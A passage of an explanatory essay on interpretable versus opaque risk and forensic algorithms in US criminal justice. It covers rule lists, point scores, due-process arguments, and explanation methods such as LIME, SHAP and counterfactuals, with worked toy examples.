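That is the whole model, and Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same county's data. A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the model predicts an arrest. If one of those offences was somebody else's, no rule applies and the prediction changes. His lawyer can work this out in a minute and doesn't have to wonder whether the explanation is faithful, because the rules are both the explanation and the model.

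CORELS chooses a list by minimising a cost:

cost = share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If it is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least one per cent of past cases to be worth including. Suppose a three-rule list gets 340 of 1,000 cases wrong. Its error rate plus its penalty is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that corrected eight cases would raise this total to 0.372, so the program would leave it out. A fourth rule that corrected fifteen would lower the total to 0.365, so the program would keep it.

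Older methods add conditions one at a time, taking whichever looks best at that moment, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS finds the list with the lowest penalty. Trying every list could take impractically long even for a fairly small dataset, so it relies on shortcuts. One uses the fact that once a rule applies to someone, later rules can't change the prediction or correct a mistake. If the first two rules alone get 380 cases wrong, every list that starts with them must have a penalty above 0.37, and the program can skip all those lists. With shortcuts like this, CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. The resulting list is optimal only for the λ and the set of allowed conditions that people choose.

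A scoring system gives points for each fact and adds them up, as Burgess did for parole in the 1920s. The simplest way to get one from data is to fit a regression and round its weights, but this tends to lose accuracy. For example, two facts with weights of 0.4 would both round to zero, although together they add 0.8 of a point. Rudin's group built a program called RiskSLIM that searches whole-number scoring systems directly. It allows each fact between −10 and 10 points, and minimises the average prediction error plus a penalty of λ for every fact with a nonzero number of points. With ten candidate facts, there are about 17 trillion possible scoring systems. RiskSLIM can find the best one, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of facts.

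Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, reproduce a scoring system that New Mexico has used to estimate the risk of new criminal activity before trial:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
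| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

Suppose the 22-year-old's two prior offences were misdemeanours that led to convictions but no jail time, and that he missed one court date last year. He scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 out of a possible 13. The current charge adds no points, which Garrett and Rudin think may surprise judges who would give it the most weight.

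### What a readable rule leaves unjustified

The Broward County list also predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man with no record, but not for any 19-year-old woman with no record. For a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences, it predicts no arrest. The prediction changes to an arrest when she turns 21 and back to no arrest when she turns 24. These oddities are easy to find in the list and might go unnoticed in a neural network, but the list can still be unfair.

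*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a statement by a group of computer scientists, says the public may demand to know why a system uses certain factors and weights, as well as what they are. For the rule list, the answer is that this combination minimized the training objective on records from one Florida county. That is a statistical reason, and a judge would need a different kind of reason to treat a young man more harshly than a young woman.

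The choice of list also leaves room for discretion. Rudin's explanation for short, accurate models is that when outcomes are hard to predict, many different models do about equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. These models can disagree about individuals. Rudin considers the variety an advantage because experts can pick the version that makes most sense to them. But a defendant might call the choice arbitrary if one list predicts they will be arrested and an equally accurate list does not.

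A more serious objection is that the list predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who offends. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have more prior offences on record for the same conduct, and the rules will then predict more arrests there. Garrett and Rudin accept that criminal records are often biased and incomplete. They note that Virginia's sentencing commission found that 35 per cent of the cases it examined did not record the defendant's race and 49 per cent of drug cases did not name the drug. They argue that lawyers and judges need interpretable models to detect such errors. They are right about mistakes in one person's file, but the rule "more than three prior offences" does not show whether the offences reflect someone's behaviour or local patrols, so detecting the bias requires a study of policing.

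Moore and colleagues ask for regular audits in every jurisdiction that uses a tool, as California requires every three years for pretrial scores. They also want tools to give a probability, because mock jurors greatly overestimate the risk that a label such as "high risk" means. The Broward County list would have to be changed to do this, since it predicts only "arrest" or "no arrest".

### Notice, a hearing and confrontation

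Garrett and Rudin turn the technical argument into a legal one for what they call a right to glass box AI. They distinguish this right from transparency, meaning access to the formula and data that outsiders need to test a model. A neural network with published weights is transparent in this sense but not interpretable.

The right is based partly on due process. *AI Due Process and Scientific Evidence* (Garrett, 2025) starts from a 1950 Supreme Court ruling that the government must give people notice and a chance to be heard when it takes away life, liberty or property. To respond to a decision, people need to know which facts it relied on. "A black box system offers no notice," Garrett says in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026).

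The Sixth Amendment also gives the accused the right to confront adverse witnesses at trial, and the Supreme Court applies that right to forensic analysts. An analyst who reports the output of an opaque model can explain how they ran it but not why it gave that result. Moore and colleagues call such a system "an accuser the defendant cannot face". This comparison goes further than settled law, since lawyers still debate whether a machine's output counts as testimony. Two other rules give Garrett and Rudin firmer support. Prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the defence, including anything that undermines a prosecution expert. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which a 2023 amendment tightened, the side that calls an expert must show that the expert used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the case.

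Garrett and Rudin argue from these rules for a presumption in favor of interpretable models, which the government could overcome only by showing something like a compelling interest in using an opaque one. They can imagine national security justifying some secrecy if independent researchers vet the system, and they accept that a future opaque model might predict so much better that the government could meet this burden. Their case for a high burden therefore depends on their claim that opaque models are currently no more accurate than interpretable ones. Rudin's proposals for legislation depend on the same claim. One would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A milder one would require sellers to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

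Putting the burden on the government also helps with a practical problem. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that police departments, prosecutors, courts and probation units lack the expertise to evaluate the tools that vendors market to them. A judge does not need that expertise to question a seven-line point score.

Companies object that disclosure would destroy trade secrets. In 2012 a Pennsylvania court accepted this argument for DNA software, reasoning that nobody could market the program if it were available free. Rudin concedes that there is no obvious way to make a business of selling a three-rule list, and proposes that governments pay developers a lump sum and publish the result. Garrett and Rudin add that a company can disclose its methods under seal, which lets the defence examine them without revealing them to competitors. Moore and colleagues think secret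 systems should have no role in justice, and would make government purchasing rules require transparency.

Another worry is that defendants will game a published model. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. This is convincing for the New Mexico score, because defendants can't change their age or past convictions, and they avoid points for missed court dates by attending court. It is less convincing for questionnaires like the one behind COMPAS, which covers problems with work and education that a defendant could misreport.

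The technical argument for interpretable models is strongest for risk scores, where they work best, but the legal argument is strongest elsewhere. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that due process requires less at bail hearings and sentencing, where courts use those scores. They also say that the vast majority of risk tools are not black boxes, since government agencies developed most of them. A right to interpretable models would therefore have the most effect in forensic science and face matching.

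### Forensic software and face matching

Many crime-scene samples contain DNA from several people. Software for such mixtures calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sample is if the suspect contributed to it than if not. In a 2015 New York case, *People v. Collins*, prosecutors wanted to tell the jury that a mixture was 972,000 times more probable if it came from Collins and two unknown people than if it came from three unknown people. The figure came from the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program written by the city medical examiner's office, which would not release the code. The judge called the program a "black box" and excluded the evidence. After a federal judge ordered disclosure of the code in 2016, experts found serious flaws, including in how the program grouped people by race. The office stopped using it, but other New York courts had already admitted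 its results.

Garrett and Rudin also cite the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing device. After New Jersey's supreme court ordered the maker to reveal its source code, outside reviewers found significant coding errors. Both cases show the harm of secrecy, but neither involved a model too complex to understand, and disclosure was enough to expose the faults. *From understanding to justifying*, an article on forensic evidence, reports that statisticians know what every parameter in the DNA models represents. Garrett and Rudin (2023), in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, nonetheless apply the same argument to DNA software, face recognition and risk scores.

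Face matching is different because the software is usually a neural network. Police often treat a match as a lead and never present it at trial, so courts rarely examine it. But a lead can still shape the evidence, as in the case of Francisco Arteaga, a robbery suspect in New Jersey. Face-recognition software matched him to surveillance footage, and an eyewitness then picked him out of a set of photographs. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that prosecutors who planned to use the match or the eyewitness must tell the defence about the program's design and operation and the database it searched. The court reasoned that if the software had picked the wrong man, the real robber would not have been among the photographs. According to Duke Law, Arteaga spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while he fought for this information.

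The order would have told Arteaga how the program worked in general, but not why it had matched his face. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that makes comparisons as a built-in step. During training, the network selects typical patches from example pictures, such as the head or throat of a certain species of bird. It classifies a new picture by finding similar patches and adding up weighted similarity scores. These comparisons are part of how the network classifies the picture, not an explanation added afterward. But the similarity scores still come from layers of unnamed units, so a lawyer could see which patches the network treats as alike without learning why. Telling bird species apart is also a different task from finding one person among millions of photographs.

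Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, a submission to the US National Institute of Justice, go further and say that black-box AI cannot be validated statistically at all. That is too strong, because a tester can give a face-matching program thousands of pairs of photographs of known people and count its mistakes without understanding its weights. *From understanding to justifying* makes this point about forensic models that use deep learning (neural networks with many layers). It adds that most forensic fields have no model that is both explainable and able to produce likelihood ratios. In those fields, a ban on opaque models would leave courts with human examiners, who are more prone to bias, according to the article.

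A ban could also hurt innocent people. *When algorithms testify*, an article on DNA evidence, argues that courts should admit AI-assisted analysis partly because it can help overturn wrongful convictions. Garrett and colleagues limit their presumption to evidence *against* defendants, so the defence could still use opaque software. Garrett and Rudin would let prosecutors use an opaque model if the government could show why no interpretable model would work, and would then accept a post hoc explanation of its output.

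## The view that an opaque model can be explained from outside

Garrett and Rudin would accept a post hoc explanation only as a last resort. Supporters of the third view think such an explanation is often all a court needs, because people already judge each other's decisions without examining each other's brains. A lawyer can ask a parole board member who voted against release what she believed about the prisoner and what she wanted to achieve.

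### Explaining by beliefs and aims

The philosopher John Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, extends this habit to neural networks. Researchers would like an explanation to be complete, faithful to the computation and easy to understand, but for large networks they often have to settle for one that is easy to understand. Zerilli thinks this is broadly the right priority when the aim is to judge whether a decision was justified, whereas Rudin treats it as a defect.

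The argument draws on Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An observer could calculate the flow of electrons, study the program's code, or treat the computer as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. The third way takes by far the least effort. It lets the observer rank the 20 or 30 legal moves, expect one of the best four, and judge the move afterwards. Zerilli claims only that something in the computer plays the same role as beliefs in predicting what it does, not that it literally has beliefs.

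Zerilli concludes that an explanation is often good enough if it is brief, like a statement of beliefs and aims, and predicts the system's outputs for other inputs much better than chance. The second condition guards against invented reasons. If someone says a judge was lenient because an offender showed remorse, but the judge is just as lenient with offenders who show none, the explanation is wrong.

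Zerilli's main example is a network for parole decisions that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and passes them through hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. Its "beliefs" are those facts plus the generalisations it learned in training, such as "high risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21". Anyone who knew these generalisations could predict many of its scores. If the network had learned to associate Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner who knew this could challenge the score on that basis without seeing the network's weights.

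The one-sentence rule for the toy network's labels meets both conditions. It predicts every label, and a court could debate its fairness without hearing of h₁. Zerilli accepts that finding such a rule is the main difficulty for a large network. He cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as a sign that it may be possible. They found in 2018 that age and number of previous convictions were enough to match the accuracy of COMPAS. Zerilli infers that those two facts predict COMPAS's own scores, but this does not follow, because two tools can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people.

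Zerilli also argues from parity. A machine that replaces an official should meet the same standard, and human brains are no easier to follow than neural networks. The predictions therefore need only be as reliable as those based on the reasons people give for their own decisions. Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how reliable those are, so the standard is hard to apply.

A harder problem is an explanation that predicts well but gives the wrong reason. In Rudin's example, an imitation of a model cites race when the model itself uses only age and criminal history. Zerilli concedes that such an explanation is somewhat misleading but calls it valuable if it predicts the scores. A researcher looking for racial disparities might agree, but a defendant needs to know whether the tool used race or something correlated with it, because the legal challenge may differ.

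Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. One medical model found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew that the model relied on asthma would still not know whether it should. A risk tool could find an equally puzzling link between some factor and rearrest, and a judge who knew the reason for a score would not know whether it was a good reason.

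### What the law asks for

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists including Doshi-Velez and Kortz found that US law varies a good deal in when it demands an explanation. A judge must explain a sentence, but a jury need not explain its verdict, partly because having to answer to the public might push jurors towards popular but legally wrong verdicts.

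The content of a legal explanation varies less. It should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the result, which means answering at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

Explaining a decision doesn't require a list of weights. Anyone who can run the toy network can see that a 22-year-old with two arrests gets the "high risk" label, that a 26-year-old with two arrests doesn't, and that age accounts for the difference. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore distinguish explanation from transparency. They would treat the program that explains as separate from the one that decides, and check how often the two agree when the inputs change slightly. A regulator could then require them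 to agree in a set proportion of cases.

Explaining a model from outside takes planning, because the developer has to store the data behind each decision and the inputs have to correspond to terms people use. Testing whether a face-matching system treats men and women differently would require a second face identical to the first except for sex. Testing for racial bias may require collecting data on race, because a model can infer race from other facts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, explanations be required for an AI system's decisions whenever they would be required of a human decision-maker.

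### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

One way to find the main factors is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It imitates the model only around one person's record:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the record.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
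4. Fit a short weighted sum to the outputs, and report the facts with the largest weights.

The 22-year-old with two arrests has a = 1, p = 2 and z = 1, where z is the toy network's score before it becomes a risk between 0 and 1. With one arrest, z would be 0, and with three it would be 2. For someone of 25 or over with two arrests, it would be −1.5. One weighted sum fits all four records exactly:

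z ≈ 2.5a + p − 3.5

LIME would report that being under 25 adds 2.5 to the score and each arrest adds 1. Now add two more neighbours, people of 25 or over with one arrest and with three, who both have z = −1. If all six records count equally, the best fit becomes:

z ≈ 2.17a + 0.5p − 2.17

The weight on each arrest has halved, although neither the defendant nor the model has changed. The wider neighbourhood includes older people, for whom a second arrest lowers the score and a third raises it again, and this dilutes the effect of arrests on young people's scores.

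No rule determines how wide a range around a point a straight-line approximation should cover. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell drew a curve with a single input and fitted straight lines around one point on it. Some lines sloped up and others down, depending on the range they covered. The line that matched the curve most closely at that point predicted a score of −10 at a place where the true score was 91.5. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the resulting uncertainty.

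The person running LIME must also choose which number to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues used the final probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that fitting a score such as z seems more natural, since a weighted sum can take any value, but the weights then no longer describe changes in the probability people see. Adding one point to z can raise the toy network's risk from 0.27 to 0.50, or only from 0.88 to 0.95.

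LIME has still proved useful for catching bad models. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, non-experts used it to pick which of two models would work better on new data. It also showed that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. Zerilli considers this an ideal case, because anyone can see without knowing the network's weights that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

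### SHAP: dividing the score among the facts

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, offer a more principled way to assign importance. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are facts about the defendant, and the payoff is the difference between the defendant's score and a comparison score. Fact *i* receives:

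φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are *n* facts, and the sum runs over every set *S* of facts that excludes *i*. In the simplest version, v(S) is the score when the facts in *S* have the defendant's values and the rest have those of a comparison person. The last bracket is the change in the score when fact *i* switches to the defendant's value. The factorials weight these changes so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the facts could switch.

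Two facts can be changed in only two orders. Suppose the comparison person is 25 or over with no arrests, so the score starts at −1. Changing age first makes no difference, and then adding two arrests raises the score by 2. Adding the arrests first lowers the score by 0.5, and then changing age raises it by 2.5. Age's contribution is the average of 0 and 2.5, which is 1.25. The arrests' contribution is the average of 2 and −0.5, which is 0.75.

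The result depends heavily on the comparison person:

| Comparison person | Share for age | Share for arrests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, no arrests | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 25 or over, one arrest | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Under 25, no arrests | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 or over, two arrests | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Every row is correct, because each is the answer to a different question. The third row explains why this defendant scores higher than other young people with clean records, and the fourth explains why the defendant scores higher than older people with the same record. Analysts usually average over a comparison group, so whoever picks the group influences which fact looks most important.

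The second row could mislead a defence lawyer. One fewer arrest would remove the "high risk" label, but the row makes age look seven times as important as arrests, so the lawyer might see no point in checking the arrest record.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing a score has certain desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the shares add up to the full difference, missingness that an absent fact gets no share, and consistency that a fact's share never falls when the model comes to depend on it more. The proof does not determine which comparison to make. Exact calculation is also impractical for long records, since each extra fact doubles the number of scores needed. Common shortcuts treat the facts as independent of each other, so they may use scores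 for impossible people, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of adult convictions.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search starts from the result the person wanted and looks for the smallest change that would have produced it. Wachter and colleagues developed their version for people affected by automated decisions in the European Union. They argued that EU data protection law gave no binding right to an explanation, and that institutions should provide counterfactuals on request anyway. Their program leaves the model alone and adjusts the person's record, x′, to minimise:

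λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the altered record and the real one, x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Suppose the target risk for the 22-year-old is 0.50, and removing one arrest counts as a distance of 1. Leaving the record unchanged gives a penalty of λ × (0.73 − 0.50)², or about 0.053λ. Removing an arrest hits the target exactly, so the penalty is just the distance, 1. When λ is 10, leaving the record unchanged has the lower penalty, 0.53. When λ is 100, that penalty rises to 5.3, so the search removes the arrest.

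Being 25 or over would also remove the label, with a risk of only 0.18. The search rejects this option because the formula penalises overshooting the target. If the goal is simply to lose the "high risk" label, both changes qualify and the distance decides between them. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that fact in the data (its median absolute deviation, or MAD):

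d = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If the tool records age in years and the typical spreads are eight years and one arrest, then turning 25, three years off, is a distance of 3/8 = 0.375, while having one fewer arrest is a distance of 1, so the defendant is told about age. In a younger group where ages typically vary by two years, turning 25 is a distance of 1.5, and the same defendant is told about the arrest instead.

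Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. With a plain measure of distance, the search produced impossible records, including a grade average of −1.6. With the rescaled measure, one black student's explanation was that their predicted grade would have been average if they had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. This exposed the model's dependence on race, but the explanations for white students never included race. Its absence from an explanation therefore does not show that it was irrelevant.

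### Which counterfactual the defendant hears

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. The two counterfactuals for the 22-year-old don't serve these three purposes equally well.

The explanation "With one arrest fewer, you would not have been labelled high risk" gives the defendant's lawyer a reason to check the record of both arrests. "At 25, you would not have been labelled high risk" is just as true, but it doesn't point to a possible error, because the defendant really is 22. It does support the objection that the tool counts youth heavily against people, although sentencing courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. Neither explanation helps the defendant much in getting a better result. Unlike a loan applicant, who can try to earn more, a defendant can't undo an arrest and can only wait to turn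 25.

The defendant usually doesn't choose which explanation to receive. An agency that wanted fewer appeals could give every young defendant only the explanation about age, and errors in arrest records would go unnoticed even though every explanation was true. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may cite only facts that are correct and can't be changed, and they recommend giving several. Two are enough in the toy case. For a tool with dozens of inputs, someone would still have to choose which ones to give, since the method appeals to companies because a limited number of counterfactuals reveals little about the formula.

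Counterfactual explanations are poorly suited to face matching. Changes to an image that a person can barely see can completely change a network's output, so the nearest counterfactual to a false match might be a photograph that looks identical to the original. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals needed more research before anyone could rely on them for images. They also accepted that explanations of single decisions can't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias.

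### Letting judges decide case by case

Someone has to decide what counts as a proper explanation. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that judges should do this gradually, through rulings on particular disputes. Her examples of counterfactuals for a person scored as high risk are being ten years older or having one fewer arrest. She expects judges to be more interested in how the whole model works and how often it errs, while defendants may need an explanation of their own result. Both might benefit from running counterfactuals themselves, and a lawyer who could do so would not depend on the ones an agency selected.

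Deeks also suggests that an expert could get around trade secrets by building a surrogate, a readable model fitted to the secret model's inputs and outputs. Researchers have done this for an opaque predictor of diabetes risk, using a decision tree that closely matched it. The approach would work only if the court made the company let the expert run the original model. Rudin and colleagues lacked that access to COMPAS, so they could offer their reconstruction of it only as a conjecture.

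Judges have good reason to demand explanations, since a higher court may reverse them for relying on a flawed tool. Deeks suggests that they had not already done so because the field was new, companies claimed secrecy and judges doubted they could understand the answers. That lack of confidence is a weakness in her plan, since a judge who doesn't know that Shapley values depend on a comparison group won't ask which group the expert used. Courts could reduce the problem by requiring experts to disclose such choices and show how other reasonable ones would change the explanation.

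### Justification instead of explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations of this kind are not what an affected person needs. The article is about credit scoring in the EU, but it relies on a general distinction between how someone reached a conclusion and what supports it. A judge may start from a hunch or a bad mood, but the parties are entitled to legal reasons, not a history of the judge's thoughts. Górski sees no point in asking for such a history from a machine. Weights and scores help developers find bugs, but lawyers who were shown the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of it. Górski would instead give people the relevant facts and rules, and an argument connecting them to the decision.

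Górski compares a credit score to expert evidence. A Polish court is not bound by an expert's opinion, and it cannot justify a ruling merely by saying the expert decided the matter. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by pointing to a score.

A justification based on legal reasons explains an official's decision if the official weighed those reasons and would have reached the same result without the model's score, as the trial judge in *Loomis* claimed. If the official followed the score and looked for legal reasons afterwards, the justification takes the place of an explanation. The defendant can then refute every stated reason and still face the same score.

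One way to check a cited reason is to change that fact and run the model again. For the 22-year-old with two arrests, "two prior arrests" passes, because the label disappears with only one. If the official justifies the "high risk" label for a 22-year-old with six arrests partly by the defendant's youth, that reason fails, because someone of 25 or over with six arrests has a risk of 0.62 and gets the same label. Nobody could know that from the justification alone, so an official who relies on a model's output still needs the methods that Górski considers inadequate for the public.

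Górski does keep some connection to the model. He suggests that a language model could write a "seemingly convincing" justification from the facts of the case and the results of technical explanations, with logical rules to help guard against false statements. But a program that can write a persuasive case for "high risk" may be able to write an equally persuasive one for "low risk" from the same file. Górski's standard lacks Zerilli's requirement that the stated reasons predict what the system does in other cases, a test that would help to expose such a justification.

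## The view that tested accuracy matters more than explanation

The fourth view holds that a court choosing a risk assessment tool should ask how often its forecasts have come true, and whether the officials who would use it forecast any better on their own. If a program can write a persuasive case for either answer, checking its accuracy might serve a court better than reading its explanations. People already rely on medicine in this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they trusted it because patients got better.

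### The charge of a double standard

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody holds judges to this standard. Judges give reasons for their sentences, but no one inspects their brains to check that those reasons produced the decision.

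The reasons judges give may be rationalisations, because a judge who has already decided what outcome is fair may search the precedents for something to support it. Judges can say how much weight they gave each factor in the sentencing law, but not how their brains arrived at those weights. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, because the trial judge saw the witness in person. An impression that nobody can review may therefore decide the case.

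Zerilli and colleagues support a right to the kind of explanation that people give each other, such as a list of the main factors and their weights. They reject only the demand for a system's inner workings. For further oversight they rely on audits, which should be stricter when more is at stake. Certification before purchase may be enough for a program that recommends films, but parole decisions also need regular checks on performance, whether a person or a program makes them.

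Zerilli and colleagues reject the argument that machines deserve stricter treatment because one program can affect millions of people, since a supreme court's rulings do too. They also dismiss the worry that nobody can punish a program for its mistakes. They argue that the threat of punishment exists to correct bad motives, which programs don't have.

Their argument about bias is weaker. They say bias is easier to remove from a program than from a person because biased data do not change the program's internal structure. But training does change it. In the toy network, training on a single past case altered a weight, and correcting that person's record later would leave the altered weight in place until someone retrained the network. Retraining is probably still easier than removing a judge's prejudice.

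### How well people know their own reasons

The charge of a double standard depends partly on evidence from psychology. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 people chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent picked the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone said no when the experimenters asked whether it could have mattered.

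In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph instead. People noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time, or about a quarter if suspicions voiced later are counted. In the remaining cases, people explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

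These experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons, but not how often judges do. Choosing stockings takes seconds and nobody has to defend the choice, whereas a judge hears arguments from both sides and knows that a higher court may read the reasons. The best-known evidence from real cases, a 2011 study of parole rulings in Israel, is disputed. It found that prisoners were less likely to succeed just before the board's food breaks. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last in each session, which could explain much of the pattern.

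Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think a related mistake explains the double standard, Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society. In their view, people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If they are right, some of the demand rests on this mistake, though correcting it might equally lead the public to ask judges for more explanation.

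### Comparing tools with real courts

According to van Wingerden and Plesničar's (2022) summary in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, the legal scholar Vincent Chiao argues that critics should compare computers with sentencing as it happens now, not with an ideal that no court has achieved.

Judges who read arrest records carry the bias of policing into their bail decisions, so the objection that risk scores do the same applies to both. Chiao therefore suggests asking how much racial disparity each way of deciding *adds* to what was already there. For example, suppose 40 per cent of people at bail hearings are black, and black people make up 50 per cent of those detained when judges decide alone and 45 per cent when judges follow a tool. The judges alone add ten percentage points and the tool adds five, though this comparison does not examine the original 40 per cent. If the tool also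 predicts at least as well as judges, as one did in a study of New York City bail records that Chiao cites, it is the better choice. If it predicts worse, the public has to decide how much accuracy to give up for less disparity.

Chiao also doubts that a criminal trial is a good place to examine a tool's design, because few lawyers or judges can evaluate its statistics. In Canada, a person seeking bail can correct a mistake in the record but can do little to challenge the weight a judge gives each fact. Chiao would let defendants correct the data and leave review of the design to an expert regulator. But the New York DNA program shows the risk of relying on officials alone, since its flaws emerged only through a court order.

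Van Wingerden and Plesničar accept that a modest improvement on current practice is worth having, but add that nobody can judge whether a change is an improvement without some idea of what sentencing should achieve. More uniform sentences and fewer rearrests are both possible goals, and a tool might advance one while setting back the other. Their test is whether a human or a machine is better able to pass a legitimate sentence. In a summary on the Leiden Law Blog, *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine*, they argue that a sentence also sends a moral message to the offender, the victim and society, and that a judge can deliver it as one moral agent to another.

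That argument has less force at a bail hearing, where the court has not yet found anyone guilty and so has no reason to express censure. At sentencing, it exposes a gap in the case for testing. A researcher can check two years after a forecast whether the person was arrested again, but no later event shows that a burglar should have received three years instead of four. Researchers could count how often a program matches the sentences that judges pass, but that test treats the judges' sentences as correct, so it could never show that the program was better than the judges. Testing can therefore settle more about forecasts and face matches than about punishments.

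### Explanations that give false comfort

Even someone who wants explanations may prefer none to a bad one. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, compare methods such as LIME and SHAP to a clerk who works for a judge deciding parole. A prisoner who was denied parole asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the prisoner's lack of a diploma as the reason.

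The clerk has found a pattern that fits the morning's cases, but the judge may never have considered diplomas. On another day, prisoners without diplomas might get parole for good behaviour. If everyone released that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the decisions just as well. The clerk leaves out shirts because he knows they are legally irrelevant, but an explanation program lacks that knowledge. The prisoner might spend a year studying for the diploma and find that it makes no difference. Babic and Cohen call such an explanation "a kind of moral sedative" because it calms people without informing them.

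An example with invented data on 150 law school applicants shows how an approximate explanation can mislead. A small neural network decides whom to admit from a test score and a grade average, and a straight-line approximation explains its decisions. The two agree closely for applicants with middling scores. But according to the approximation, an applicant with a very high test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, while the network requires at least 3.4.

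This criticism applies to imitations of a model, and much less to a counterfactual checked by running the model itself. Babic and Cohen also favour a presumption for interpretable models rather than relying on testing alone, and they give criminal justice as a prime example of a field where society should accept some loss of accuracy to see the real reasons. Their argument therefore supports the case for testing against Zerilli's view of explanation, but not against Rudin's. Whether a court has to accept any loss of accuracy is a separate question. In *Sentencing and the Conflict Between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency*, Ryberg and Petersen (2022) observe that people often simply assume that a more transparent tool will predict less well.

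### What a judge's reasons do

Defenders of explanation can accept that a judge's stated reasons are sometimes not the real cause of the sentence. The reasons still have legal effects. Suppose a judge adds two years because the defendant showed no remorse. The defence can check the transcript for an apology, and an appeal court can decide whether remorse deserves that much weight. Future defendants who do show remorse can also use the judge's reasoning to argue for a shorter sentence.

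A judge's false reasons can help expose hidden ones. Babic and Cohen imagine a racist judge who cites lack of remorse when sentencing every black defendant but never when sentencing white defendants. Each sentence looks proper on its own, but anyone who compares the stated reasons across cases can see the pattern. A lawyer who is given only a score, such as 0.73, has much less to compare.

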